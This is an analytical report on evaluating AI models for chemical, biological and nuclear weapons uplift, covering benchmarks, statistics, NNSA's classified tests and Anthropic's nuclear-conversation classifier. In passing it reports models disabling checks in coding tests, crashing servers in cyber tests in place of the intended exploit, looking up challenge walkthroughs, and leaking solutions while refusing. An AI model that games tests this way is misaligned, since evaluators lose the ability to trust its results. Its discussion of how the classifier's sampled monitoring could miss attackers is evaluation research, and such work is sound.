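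Refusals can also contain answers. In SecureBio's protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined and then gave much of the solution while describing a supposedly safer alternative. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, classes such responses as "partial disclosure". Its other categories are clean refusals, answers and two kinds of failure to identify the molecule. Its overall index is a geometric mean that penalises a model for refusing everything or answering everything. But the index leaves out partial disclosures, so a model isn't penalised for often revealing chemical information before it refuses.

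Results are harder to interpret when one figure combines knowledge and refusals. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* proposed a warning line for biology based on both WMDP accuracy and refusal rates. Most models crossed it, but that result alone doesn't show whether they scored too high on WMDP or refused too few requests. High accuracy might call for restricting access to a model, and a low refusal rate for better safeguards.

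Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, expected models in DualChem to refuse more often when a question had high risk and low benefit, and to answer more often when it had low risk and high benefit. She found no such relationship. This is more worrying than models answering flagged questions, since a good chemistry assistant ought to answer many ambiguous ones.

Models may treat DualChem's questions much alike because the questions are ambiguous by design and most of them may carry a middling risk. Even a model with excellent judgement would then respond to them similarly. Scale could rule out this explanation by publishing the spread of the experts' ratings. It is somewhat less likely because *CyberDualEval* (2026) also found that models responded too little to the difference between low-risk and high-risk requests. Its 1,290 cybersecurity tasks range from analysing a software flaw to writing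 an attack that exploits it.

### Scores since 2024

WMDP mainly measured knowledge of facts. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) concentrates on practical laboratory problems, such as working out why an experiment failed, and some questions include images. Its writers tried to exclude questions whose answers could be looked up. According to Ho and Berg, the VCT's developers found that expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities.

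GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 per cent, more than any of the experts who took the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored every expert too. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) reports that models had also overtaken experts on other tests. Justen ran 27 models on eight benchmarks, ten times each, and found that the models of April 2025 did far better than those of late 2022.

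*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives scores on WMDP's chemistry questions for the new model it describes and several others. The table below also includes SecureBio's results for GPT-5.5 and Scale's results for DualChem. The rows aren't comparable with one another because the questions differ in difficulty and format.

| Question set | Content | Model score | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
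| WMDP, chemistry part | 408 four-option questions | 58.6% to 78.2% | None given |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 questions on practical virology | 52.0% | Experts averaged 22.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2% | Model beat every expert tested |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on high-concern pathogens | 64.7% | Model beat every expert tested |
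| World Class Bio | 96 free-answer questions on rare expert knowledge | 53.2% | Model beat every expert but one, who answered two questions |
| DualChem | 600 questions on dual-use chemistry | About 50% typical, 67% best | None reported |

The scores in the human column deserve some caution because SecureBio often gives each expert only part of a test, and an individual expert's score can rest on few questions. The exception in the World Class Bio row is based on only two questions, so it means little.

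### How precise is 67 per cent?

The 600 questions in DualChem are a sample of the many that its writers could have asked. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With *p* = 0.67 and *n* = 600, the margin is 3.8 percentage points, so the best model's true level plausibly lies between 63 and 71 per cent. For the same score on a subset of 60 questions, the margin is 11.9 points and the range is 55 to 79 per cent. A score for one branch of chemistry is therefore much less precise than a score for the whole set, and halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

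Treating the questions as independent probably understates the margin. If the 600 questions came in 60 groups of ten near-copies, and a model tended to get all of a group right or all of it wrong, the set would give only about as much information as 60 independent questions. The margin would then be 12 points again.

Picking the best of 30 models also favours lucky ones. If all 30 were equally good and their errors were independent, the top score would exceed the true level by about 4 points on average. The effect is smaller when all the models take the same questions, and in both cases it is far too small to explain the 17-point gap between DualChem's typical and best scores.

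Published margins of error can be misleading because they don't all measure the same kind of uncertainty. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", or performance on the exact questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", or performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score on World Class Bio as 53.2 per cent, plus or minus 0.6. With 96 questions, a margin that small almost certainly reflects only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions. If the score is used to estimate performance in expert biology generally, the formula gives a margin of up to 10 points. For the virology test, it gives a margin of up to 5.5 points, compared with the published 0.3.

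For judging danger, the wider margin is normally the right one, since an attacker won't ask the benchmark's questions. The choice of margin matters most when two models' scores are close. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* reports 84.5 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 83.3 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on 99 problems in medicinal chemistry (a test of research ability, not focused on hazards). The margin on each score could be as large as 7 points, so a fresh set of problems could easily reverse their order. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.2 per cent, a gap too large for either margin to explain.

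NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks asks testers to report confidence intervals or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft*. CAISI wrote that guidance, so the full DualChem results probably include these figures.

### Leaked questions

If a test's questions and answers were in a model's training data, the model may still be able to repeat those answers to a user, so the memorised knowledge is real. But its score no longer indicates how well it would answer similar questions that the test leaves out.

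WMDP is the most exposed, since anyone can download it. Li and colleagues published it because secret tests keep outside researchers from studying the risk or working on remedies. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale, by contrast, had held out the DualChem data so that no model had seen it.

Test-writers can also publish only part of a set. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues released 500 of the 1,010 prompts in *FORTRESS*, a Scale test of safeguards. If a knowledge test is split this way, testers can look for leakage by comparing scores on the public and private halves. This catches only large leaks, because with 500 questions in each half and scores near 67 per cent, chance alone can produce a gap of about 6 points.

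A question set also becomes less secret with use, because developers run most frontier models on their own computers and so receive the questions when those models are tested. Running 30 models on DualChem may have exposed its questions to several developers, and keeping them secret now depends on what those companies agreed to do with their records. A NIST programme called the AI Technology Evaluation avoids this problem by having developers submit their models to an isolated environment, where they are tested on unpublished data. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* lists the programme's first subjects as quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it isn't yet a weapons test.

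A model with internet access can also find answers during the test. CAISI's staff found in their own logs that models had looked up walkthroughs for cybersecurity challenges. NIST calls this "solution contamination". Cutting off internet access prevents it, but an attacker would have that access, so testers who cut it off may underestimate how useful the model would be.

### Scores near the ceiling

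Testers call a benchmark saturated when every leading model gets nearly everything right, because the scores then no longer distinguish the models. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, quantifies this loss by estimating each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its simplest version, the information a question provides about ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a right answer. A question that a model gets right 98 per cent of the time provides about a thirteenth as much information as one it gets right half the time.

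Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, applied the method for RAND, a policy research organisation. They found that many benchmark tasks were no longer informative, but a group of harder ones still showed differences between the models. The models' recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

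An average can hide such gains. Suppose an old model and a new one both score 98 per cent on the easier four-fifths of a test, but on the hard remaining fifth the old model scores 20 per cent and the new one 60. The score on the hard part has tripled, but the overall score has risen only from 82 to 90 per cent. Someone who looked only at the overall score could conclude that progress was slowing.

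Writing harder questions is difficult because experts are not very good at predicting which questions will be hard for models. NIST researchers analysed 22 models' results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and found that the writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Writers therefore have to try new questions on models, which risks leaking the questions.

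A model can outscore every human expert on a test before the test is saturated. GPT-5.5 beat every expert on the virology test but still missed almost half the marks, so the test can rank better models for some time. It can no longer show how those models compare with people, except that they are ahead. Once a test is saturated, it is useful only for screening small or specialised models, because a low score from one of them is still informative.

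### Guessing and elimination

Random guessing on a four-option test scores 25 per cent on average. A model may do better without knowing the answer, because wrong options are often easy to spot. Their wording may be too absolute, or they may contradict a basic fact that has little to do with the hazard.

The highest WMDP chemistry score in *Beam Model Technical Report* is 78.2 per cent. A model with that score knows about 71 per cent of the answers if it guesses the rest from all four options, but only about 56 per cent if it can always rule out two options from the wording. For the lowest score, 58.6 per cent, the equivalent figures are 45 and 17 per cent. The scores alone can't show which assumption is closer to the truth, and the choice makes a larger difference for the weaker models.

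The testing method can also lower scores. The Beam team compared the likelihoods that each model assigned to the possible answers, without asking it to write anything. A model tested this way can't refuse to answer, but it also can't reason step by step, which would probably improve its answers.

SecureBio makes guessing harder by requiring a model to select every correct statement in a list. A model that marks five statements true or false at random has a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right. World Class Bio has no answer options. The model writes its own answer, and a grader checks it for points it must contain and points it must not. This largely prevents a model from finding the answer by elimination, but the score then depends on the grader.

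### Automatic graders

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so testers increasingly use another language model as the grader. Persaud, Lee and colleagues built one at RAND to mark laboratory instructions written by 11 models (*Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, 2025). The instructions covered common procedures that could help someone make a harmless stand-in for a biological threat. The grader matched human experts in preliminary checks, but the researchers wanted a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions.

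They also had trouble writing marking schemes that dealt properly with the order of steps. This is a serious weakness in a test of laboratory instructions, because a grader that ticks off each required step could give full marks to a protocol that has them all in the wrong order and would fail in the laboratory. Knight and colleagues gave each FORTRESS prompt its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions, which makes the grader's job simpler, but someone still has to think of the right questions beforehand.

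Adding more questions doesn't correct for grading errors. If a grader wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct answers and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of incorrect ones, a model whose true accuracy is 20 per cent will score 27 per cent, and one whose true accuracy is 90 per cent will score 86.5 per cent. The weaker model therefore looks more dangerous than it is, and the stronger one less dangerous. At a true accuracy of 60 per cent, the errors nearly cancel out and the model scores 61 per cent.

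The remedy is to have people mark some of the same answers as the software. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends doing this on a representative sample. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union. If experts and software agree on 95 per cent of 200 answers, the margin of error on that figure is about 3 percentage points. But a representative sample may contain few of the answers that a grader is most likely to misjudge, which are confident, fluent and wrong, so testers should probably add extra examples of them.

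A model may also exploit the scoring system. CAISI found models disabling checks in coding tests and crashing servers in cyber tests instead of exploiting the intended flaw. A chemistry test with fixed answers gives a model far fewer ways to do this than a task in which it can run software.

### From answers to laboratory work

Li and colleagues themselves warn that a model with a high WMDP score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to turn what it knows into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. The results Scale released have a similar limitation because they cover only models working alone, although Sehwag told FedScoop that Scale wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model in chemistry.

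A benchmark score may overstate the help a novice would get from a model, even on questions that need no laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to models for biology tasks and found that the models often did better alone than the novices did with their help.

A question-set score could understate how much a model helps an expert user. Three SecureBio researchers with doctorates spent about 22 hours in open conversation with the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. When one of them gave a model a research aim and a set of samples, it proposed experiments that largely matched a real follow-up study. That study was unpublished, so the model can't simply have recalled it. No question set in the table measures this sort of planning well.

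In the same conversations, the model made a mistake that a benchmark might also miss. It misread a published paper, then repeated and reinforced its false conclusion until the researcher pointed out the error. A novice would probably have believed the conclusion.

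## Nuclear tests that use classified knowledge

The public question set WMDP covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but not nuclear weapons. Writing a good nuclear section for it would be legally difficult, because US law keeps the most important facts secret and bars the people who know them from writing them down for a company.

### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. The government has declassified nearly everything about ordinary power reactors and much of the basic physics of weapons, and most of what remains restricted is engineering detail.

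Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever thought of it, and no official has to classify it. Other American secrets become secret only when an official classifies them, and officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. In 1979 the government relied on the born-secret rule to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked from open sources and interviews. A judge granted an injunction, but the government dropped the case after other people published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule can constitutionally cover a private person's own work.

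A chatbot could also combine several public documents and write down a design detail that is correct and still secret. Under the government's 1979 reading of the law, that text would be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared, even if neither the company nor the user knew it was correct. No court appears to have ruled on such a case.

A developer can write nuclear questions from textbooks, but it can't know whether they cover the parts of a weapons project where the secrets matter, or which of its model's answers are right. It may not even be able to learn the result, because telling someone that an answer is right confirms a secret, and telling them that it is wrong narrows the possibilities. For the same reason, Department of Energy officials have long refused to comment on whether published claims about weapon design are accurate. A developer can get clearances for a few employees, but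 they couldn't tell their uncleared colleagues exactly what needed fixing.

Even a total score can reveal an answer. Suppose a company knew the questions in a 50-question test and submitted its model twice, changing only one answer. If the score rose from 30 to 31, the company would know the new answer was correct. NNSA can prevent this by keeping the questions secret and reporting only approximate results, but then the company learns less about what to fix.

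### The facility that Memorandum 25 described

In Memorandum 25, the Biden administration wanted NNSA to run companies' models on machines that could hold Restricted Data, so that the agency's experts could check the models' answers against classified information. Trump has since rescinded the memorandum.

NNSA's classified tests would use Restricted Data and "relevant classified threat information", which presumably means what intelligence agencies know about who is seeking a weapon and where they are stuck. Testers can use weapons data only to check whether a model's answers are right, but threat information would help them judge whether anyone needs those answers, which is closer to measuring uplift.

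The memorandum asked for automated evaluations because weapons scientists can't read thousands of answers every time a company releases a model. But automation is difficult here because software that marks open-ended answers needs the classified answer key. If that software is a language model, NNSA has to bring it into the classified facility too. The interface for human red-teamers matters because it lets experts follow up on half-right answers, as a determined user would, which a fixed question set doesn't allow.

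The arrangements for moving models into the facility had to work for the government's own models, companies' private models, and "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. NNSA can test an open-weight model without permission. A private model is one of its developer's most valuable possessions, so the developer will want guarantees about who can copy it.

What a test of a fine-tuned model shows depends heavily on the training material. If NNSA's staff fine-tuned a model on Restricted Data, they would learn how useful it could be to a weapons laboratory that already had the secrets, but much less about how useful it could be to an outsider without them. Fine-tuning on public technical literature would more closely imitate what an attacker could do. It would also avoid creating a model that contains secrets and can never leave a secure facility. The memorandum didn't specify which material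 to use.

NNSA had to share its results with the Commerce Department's testing centre, then named the AI Safety Institute, within thirty days, as far as classification allowed. In its yearly assessment for the President, NNSA also had to state whether action was needed to prevent the unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data, so officials evidently thought that a commercial model might produce some. If one did, NNSA would have trouble telling the company what to block, because a precise instruction would identify the secret and a vague one might make the model refuse to help physics students.

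It isn't clear how much of the facility NNSA built. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that the agency worked with Amazon Web Services and authorised its first cloud environment for secret information and Restricted Data. The environment's stated purpose is to support the Genesis Mission, a government programme for using AI in science, though a similar environment would suit model testing.

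Brandon Williams, who runs NNSA, said there that the government "can no longer set the pace" in computing and could no longer have procurement cycles of five to seven years. Slow procurement is at least as serious a problem for testing as for science, because a test facility that took five years to buy would have been designed for models that hardly anyone still used.

### Claude in a Top Secret cloud

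NNSA's best-documented partnership is with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, dates the formal partnership to February 2024. Red-teaming began that April.

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (November 2024) describes the pilot. Anthropic used its existing partnership with AWS to prepare Claude for government use, and NNSA's experts tested Claude 3 Sonnet in a Top Secret environment. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such an environment. The pilot was due to run until February 2025, which gave NNSA time to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well.

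Both models were already on sale when NNSA tested them, and Claude 3 Sonnet was the middle of three sizes and less capable than the largest. The pilot therefore looks more like a trial of the testing method than a check before release.

"Top Secret" is a level of secrecy, whereas Restricted Data is a category of information with its own access rules. A computer system approved for one isn't automatically approved for the other. If the NNSA cloud that FedScoop describes was the agency's first with general approval for Restricted Data, the 2024 testers may not have been free to put such data into their questions, unless the pilot had a narrower approval of its own. They could still have compared Claude's answers with what they knew.

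Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that the government needed to test whether AI could produce outputs that "potentially represent nuclear or radiological risks". That wording is close to "may represent" in Biden's 2023 order. It isn't public whether NNSA also tried to estimate uplift, for instance by comparing Claude's help with what a good library provides.

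### Almost no published results

The scores, number of questions and overall findings from NNSA's tests of Claude are not public. In 2024 Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. By February 2026 its position was not to publish them. Anthropic runs no nuclear tests of its own, and NNSA gives it "only high-level metrics and guidance", so the company may know little about what Claude got right.

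This makes one conclusion in the Opus 4.6 card hard to assess. Anthropic decided that the model fell short of the CBRN-4 threshold, the point at which a model could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, but the card gives test results only for biology. For the nuclear part, readers can't see the NNSA summary, so they have to trust Anthropic's reading of it.

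Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published that September, uses different thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, which cover only chemical and biological weapons. Its contents list has no nuclear heading. This doesn't show that NNSA stopped testing, because a company can drop a subject from its published thresholds and still let the government examine it.

A political dispute gives a stronger reason to question whether the tests continued. Defense One's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease all use" of Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its models. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary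 Pete Hegseth also designated the company a "supply chain risk". Read literally, Trump's order would have ended the tests, because NNSA can't red-team Claude without using it. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House later led a thaw with the company, before another quarrel in June. None of these accounts establishes whether NNSA kept testing Claude. The Department of Energy's undated web page *AI* says in the present tense that the department leads such testing through NNSA, but it doesn't name any models.

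OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 on nuclear and radiological questions based only on unclassified information. The model's system card, from February 2025, says that a comprehensive assessment would require working with the Department of Energy. That April, the company moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of subjects for further research, separate from the risks for which it sets formal thresholds. An unclassified test can show that a model has mastered the open literature, but not whether it fills in what that literature leaves out, which NNSA is best placed to check.

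### A classifier built from NNSA's list

The main public product of the partnership is a classifier, software that sorts conversations into categories as a spam filter sorts email. The classifier is a safeguard, and its accuracy doesn't measure Claude's knowledge of weapons.

The classifier avoided the secrecy problem. After about a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company. Anthropic explained in August 2025 that its staff could use the list to build defences. They needed to know what sort of conversation to look for, but not whether any particular answer from Claude was correct. The list must still be somewhat sensitive, since it shows what worries NNSA.

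Anthropic didn't want to give NNSA its users' conversations to test the classifier, so its staff used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. They ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 artificial prompts.

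In this test the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. It missed the other 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*.

The classifier is probably slightly less accurate than these figures suggest. If Anthropic refined it on the same prompts it used for the final score, the classifier had an advantage it wouldn't have with new prompts. A few people and programs may also have written most of the prompts, so the prompts are likely to be more alike than real conversations are.

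Anthropic then used the classifier to monitor a percentage of real Claude traffic. It caught deliberately concerning prompts that some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know about the classifier, were sending as part of their routine work. This is better evidence than the artificial test because nobody wrote those prompts with the classifier in mind. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of these prompts there were or whether the classifier missed any.

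The flagging tool also made mistakes that hadn't appeared in the test. When events in the Middle East got people talking about nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless.

The classifier works only from the text of a conversation, so it can't quite tell a scientist asking about reactors from a spy looking for weapons secrets, although Axios describes it as able to. It may flag a weapons historian, and it can't identify a spy who asks only what a student would ask.

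Because the classifier covers only part of the traffic, the 94.8 per cent figure overstates the share of concerning conversations it catches. If the company monitored a hypothetical tenth of conversations, the classifier would catch about 9.5 per cent of the concerning ones. But a weapons project would take many conversations. If the monitored tenth were chosen at random and the classifier's errors were independent, someone who had 20 concerning conversations would have an 86 per cent chance of triggering at least one flag. If the company instead chose a tenth of its users and monitored everything they wrote, nine attackers in ten would not be monitored.

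Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily use the classifier. No other developer seems to have announced doing so. The classifier is of little use for open-weight models, because people can run them on their own computers, where no company sees the conversation.

### Why most alarms could be false

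Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, if what it looks for is rare enough. Let *b* be the share of conversations that are concerning, *d* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged conversation really is concerning is then

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

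Suppose, for illustration, that 1 conversation in 100,000 is concerning, and that the classifier flags 95 per cent of concerning conversations and 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. In ten million conversations, it would flag 95 of the 100 concerning ones and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 flag in 500 would be correct.

Anthropic's test found no false alarms, a result that is more reassuring the more harmless prompts the test included. The company doesn't give that number, but it can be estimated from the published percentages. With no false alarms, every wrong label was a missed harmful prompt. Since 3.8 per cent of all prompts were labelled wrongly and 5.2 per cent of the harmful ones were missed, harmful prompts made up 3.8 / 5.2, or about 73 per cent, of the total. The other 27 per cent were harmless. If there were between 300 and 400 prompts in total, about 80 to 110 of them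 were harmless.

If the true false-alarm rate is *f*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* independent harmless prompts is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *f* is about 3/*n*, so statisticians treat 3/*n* as the highest plausible rate when a test produces no false alarms. Here 3/*n* is about 3 to 4 per cent, several times the 0.5 per cent in the example.

The table shows what different false-alarm rates would mean for the same ten million conversations. The last column gives the number of harmless prompts testers would need to run without a false alarm to support a claim that the rate is no higher than the one listed.

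| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Harmless prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 370,000 | 1 in 3,900 | 81 |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 1 in 527 | 600 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 1 in 2 | 300,000 |

For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the share of conversations that are concerning. Anthropic can estimate this rate from real traffic, which is more practical than writing 300,000 artificial prompts and having NNSA check them. Nearly all real conversations are harmless, so the share of all real conversations that the classifier flags is a good estimate of its false-alarm rate. Anthropic could publish this figure without revealing anything secret.

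The table overstates false alarms because it applies a single false-alarm rate to every conversation, including requests for recipes and spreadsheet help, which the classifier would almost never flag. The harmless prompts in the test were presumably harder to classify, since the classifier was meant to separate weapons talk from other nuclear subjects. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 is about a nuclear subject, and that the classifier flags 3.7 per cent of the harmless ones among these and no other harmless ones. It would then raise only about 370 false alarms in ten million conversations, and 1 flag in 5 would be correct. False alarms can rise during a crisis, as the Middle East example shows, because people have more nuclear conversations and these more closely resemble the ones on NNSA's list.

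Even an imperfect second check helps a lot. The original example had 95 correct flags and 50,000 false ones. If a reviewing tool keeps 95 per cent of the correct flags and dismisses 99 per cent of the false ones, about 90 correct flags and 500 false ones remain. Roughly 1 in 6 or 7 is then correct, and a person could read them all, although the tool would miss five more conversations that had been correctly flagged.

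The harm from false alarms depends on what the company does with a flagged conversation. If it only sends the conversation to another program, 50,000 flags are a small burden. If it blocks the conversation, the false alarms would frustrate many engineering students. If it reports the user to the authorities, even 1 correct flag in 5 would be a poor basis for acting without further checks.

### Do chatbots matter for nuclear weapons?

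Sceptics think that these tests address a minor danger. The basic science is eighty years old, and American scientists worked it out without modern computers. Between 1964 and 1967, the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California ran the Nth Country Experiment, in which a few physicists with new doctorates and no access to secrets tried to design a bomb from the open literature. Weapons experts judged their design credible. To sceptics, a chatbot's summary of the same literature doesn't seem to add much to what such physicists could already do.

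The experiment supports the sceptics less than it first appears. The physicists had years of advanced training, worked on the problem for a long time, and could ask the laboratory what an imagined experiment would show. A model that replaced some of that training and feedback would help people who have neither. But the model would also need to be right, and a user without the training would find it very hard to tell a sound design from a plausible mistake.

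Materials are a much bigger obstacle. Making plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide, and governments guard the existing stocks. As in the five-stage example, help with the other stages can't make up for the hardest one. If a group has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting enough material, perfect help with everything else would leave its overall chance of success at 0.1 per cent or less. This argument is very strong for an individual or a small terrorist group.

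The Department of Energy's testing also covers proliferation, which includes buying controlled equipment and running the plants that make nuclear material. Written advice can't provide a factory, but it might save time for a state that is already building one by helping engineers find out why something doesn't work. Anthropic's CBRN-4 threshold concerned this sort of user, and its examples in the Opus 4.6 card included "a substantial acceleration in existing processes".

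The materials argument is also weaker for radiological weapons, which NNSA tests for too. These are easier to make because they need no plutonium or enriched uranium, and hospitals and industry use radioactive sources all over the world. A radiological attack would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear explosion, and most of the damage would come from contamination and panic.

Someone can work out a secret from public facts, as the government claimed Morland had done in 1979. This weakens a further objection, that a model can't reveal secrets because companies train it mostly on public text, which isn't supposed to contain Restricted Data. Memorandum 25 warned that AI had shown it could extract "previously inaccessible insight from redacted and anonymized data", and told the Department of Energy, among others, to consider what this meant for declassification. The warning was about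 such data in general, and the Biden administration gave no nuclear example.

Some accurate classified information may also be on the internet already, mixed with errors and inventions, and the government won't say which claims are true. A model that has never seen a classified document could help by picking out the claims that fit together, but it could equally pick out a consistent set of false ones. NNSA's experts can tell the difference, so classified tests are a good way to find out which a model does. Unless the results are published, though, neither side can use them in public.

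NNSA's plans provide some evidence that AI can help with weapons work. The Department of Energy is exploring the use of AI throughout the life of American nuclear weapons, from discovering materials to design and manufacturing. Much of this involves specialised models that speed up detailed simulations, and NNSA has decades of weapons data and some of the world's largest computers. A new nuclear state would have much less data and computing power. The plans show that AI is useful to an established weapons programme, but not that a chatbot is useful to a beginner.

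The classifier is weak evidence for or against a real danger. Anthropic would have some reason to build a filter for nuclear conversations even if Claude knew nothing dangerous, since it makes the company look responsible at fairly low cost. NNSA gains a role in a fast-growing field. A sceptic may fairly suspect both of overstating the danger, but the same facts would also fit if the tests had found something worrying and the two organisations had responded sensibly.

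The sceptics are probably right about individuals and small groups, who would struggle to get the materials. States are a harder case, particularly one that already has material, or the plants to make it, but lacks experienced designers. Such a state would be foolish to do secret work on an American company's servers, where a classifier might flag it and the company could read the conversation. It would be more likely to run an open-weight model on its own machines. NNSA can test those models without any company's consent, and its classified knowledge would probably be most useful there.

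## Trials of whether AI helps people do the work

Uplift depends on the person as well as the model, so researchers have to measure it by watching people work with and without the model. Most public trials are in biology, where a harmless experiment can require much the same skills as a dangerous one.

The simplest step beyond a question set is for experts to give a model a realistic task and judge what it writes, still without involving a user. This shows whether a high benchmark score reflects real knowledge and gives some idea of whether that knowledge would be useful.

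In a planning trial, researchers randomly give some people a model as well as the internet and others only the internet, then compare the plans they write. The comparison tests whether people could have found the same help elsewhere. (The Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s was roughly a planning trial with no control group and no AI.)

In a laboratory trial, both groups do physical work on harmless proxy tasks. Only this design can show whether a model helps people complete a practical step they otherwise couldn't, and only for the steps the researchers include. Like any other test of a model, it can't show whether anyone would attempt an attack.

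### Judging answers and plans

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers models released up to October 2025. The institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one on chemistry and one on biology. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best scored roughly 61 per cent, about 60 per cent higher than the experts. Chemistry results were behind but catching up quickly. On questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment, the best models scored almost 90 per cent higher than experts.

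The institute also asks models to write protocols, or step-by-step laboratory instructions. Language models mark each protocol out of ten, and a mark below five means that something essential is missing. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024. The institute checked the marking by testing some protocols in a laboratory. These tests are better evidence than a multiple-choice score, but they show only that the instructions were sound and do not establish whether a beginner could follow them.

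In a planning trial, the institute found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so 4.7 times the odds doesn't mean 4.7 times the success rate. The institute gives only the odds ratio, and the increase in the success rate depends on what share of the internet group succeeded. If 10 per cent did, the model group's rate would be about 34 per cent. If half did, it would be about 82 per cent.

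Two American planning studies had found much less in early 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) described a RAND exercise in which 15 teams of three planned a biological attack with or without a model. There was no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. With so few teams, one unusually able team could have hidden a real effect of the model or produced a false one. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their method was sensitive to who was in each team.

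OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and randomly assigned some of each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Their tasks covered each stage of making a biological threat, from the idea to release. If OpenAI split each set of 50 evenly, it compared groups of about 25. With groups that small, researchers have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect only if the typical model user outscores nearly four-fifths of the control group, so OpenAI could easily have missed a smaller effect.

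Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither study was conclusive and that both were more useful as guides to better research. That caution was justified, because later planning studies had very different results. In February 2026 Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of on-screen biology tasks. The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets where that comparison was possible. The studies used different tasks, so the change from no clear effect to a fourfold one is only a rough guide to progress. Still, writing a credible plan was probably much less of an obstacle by 2025 than it had been in GPT-4's time.

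### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

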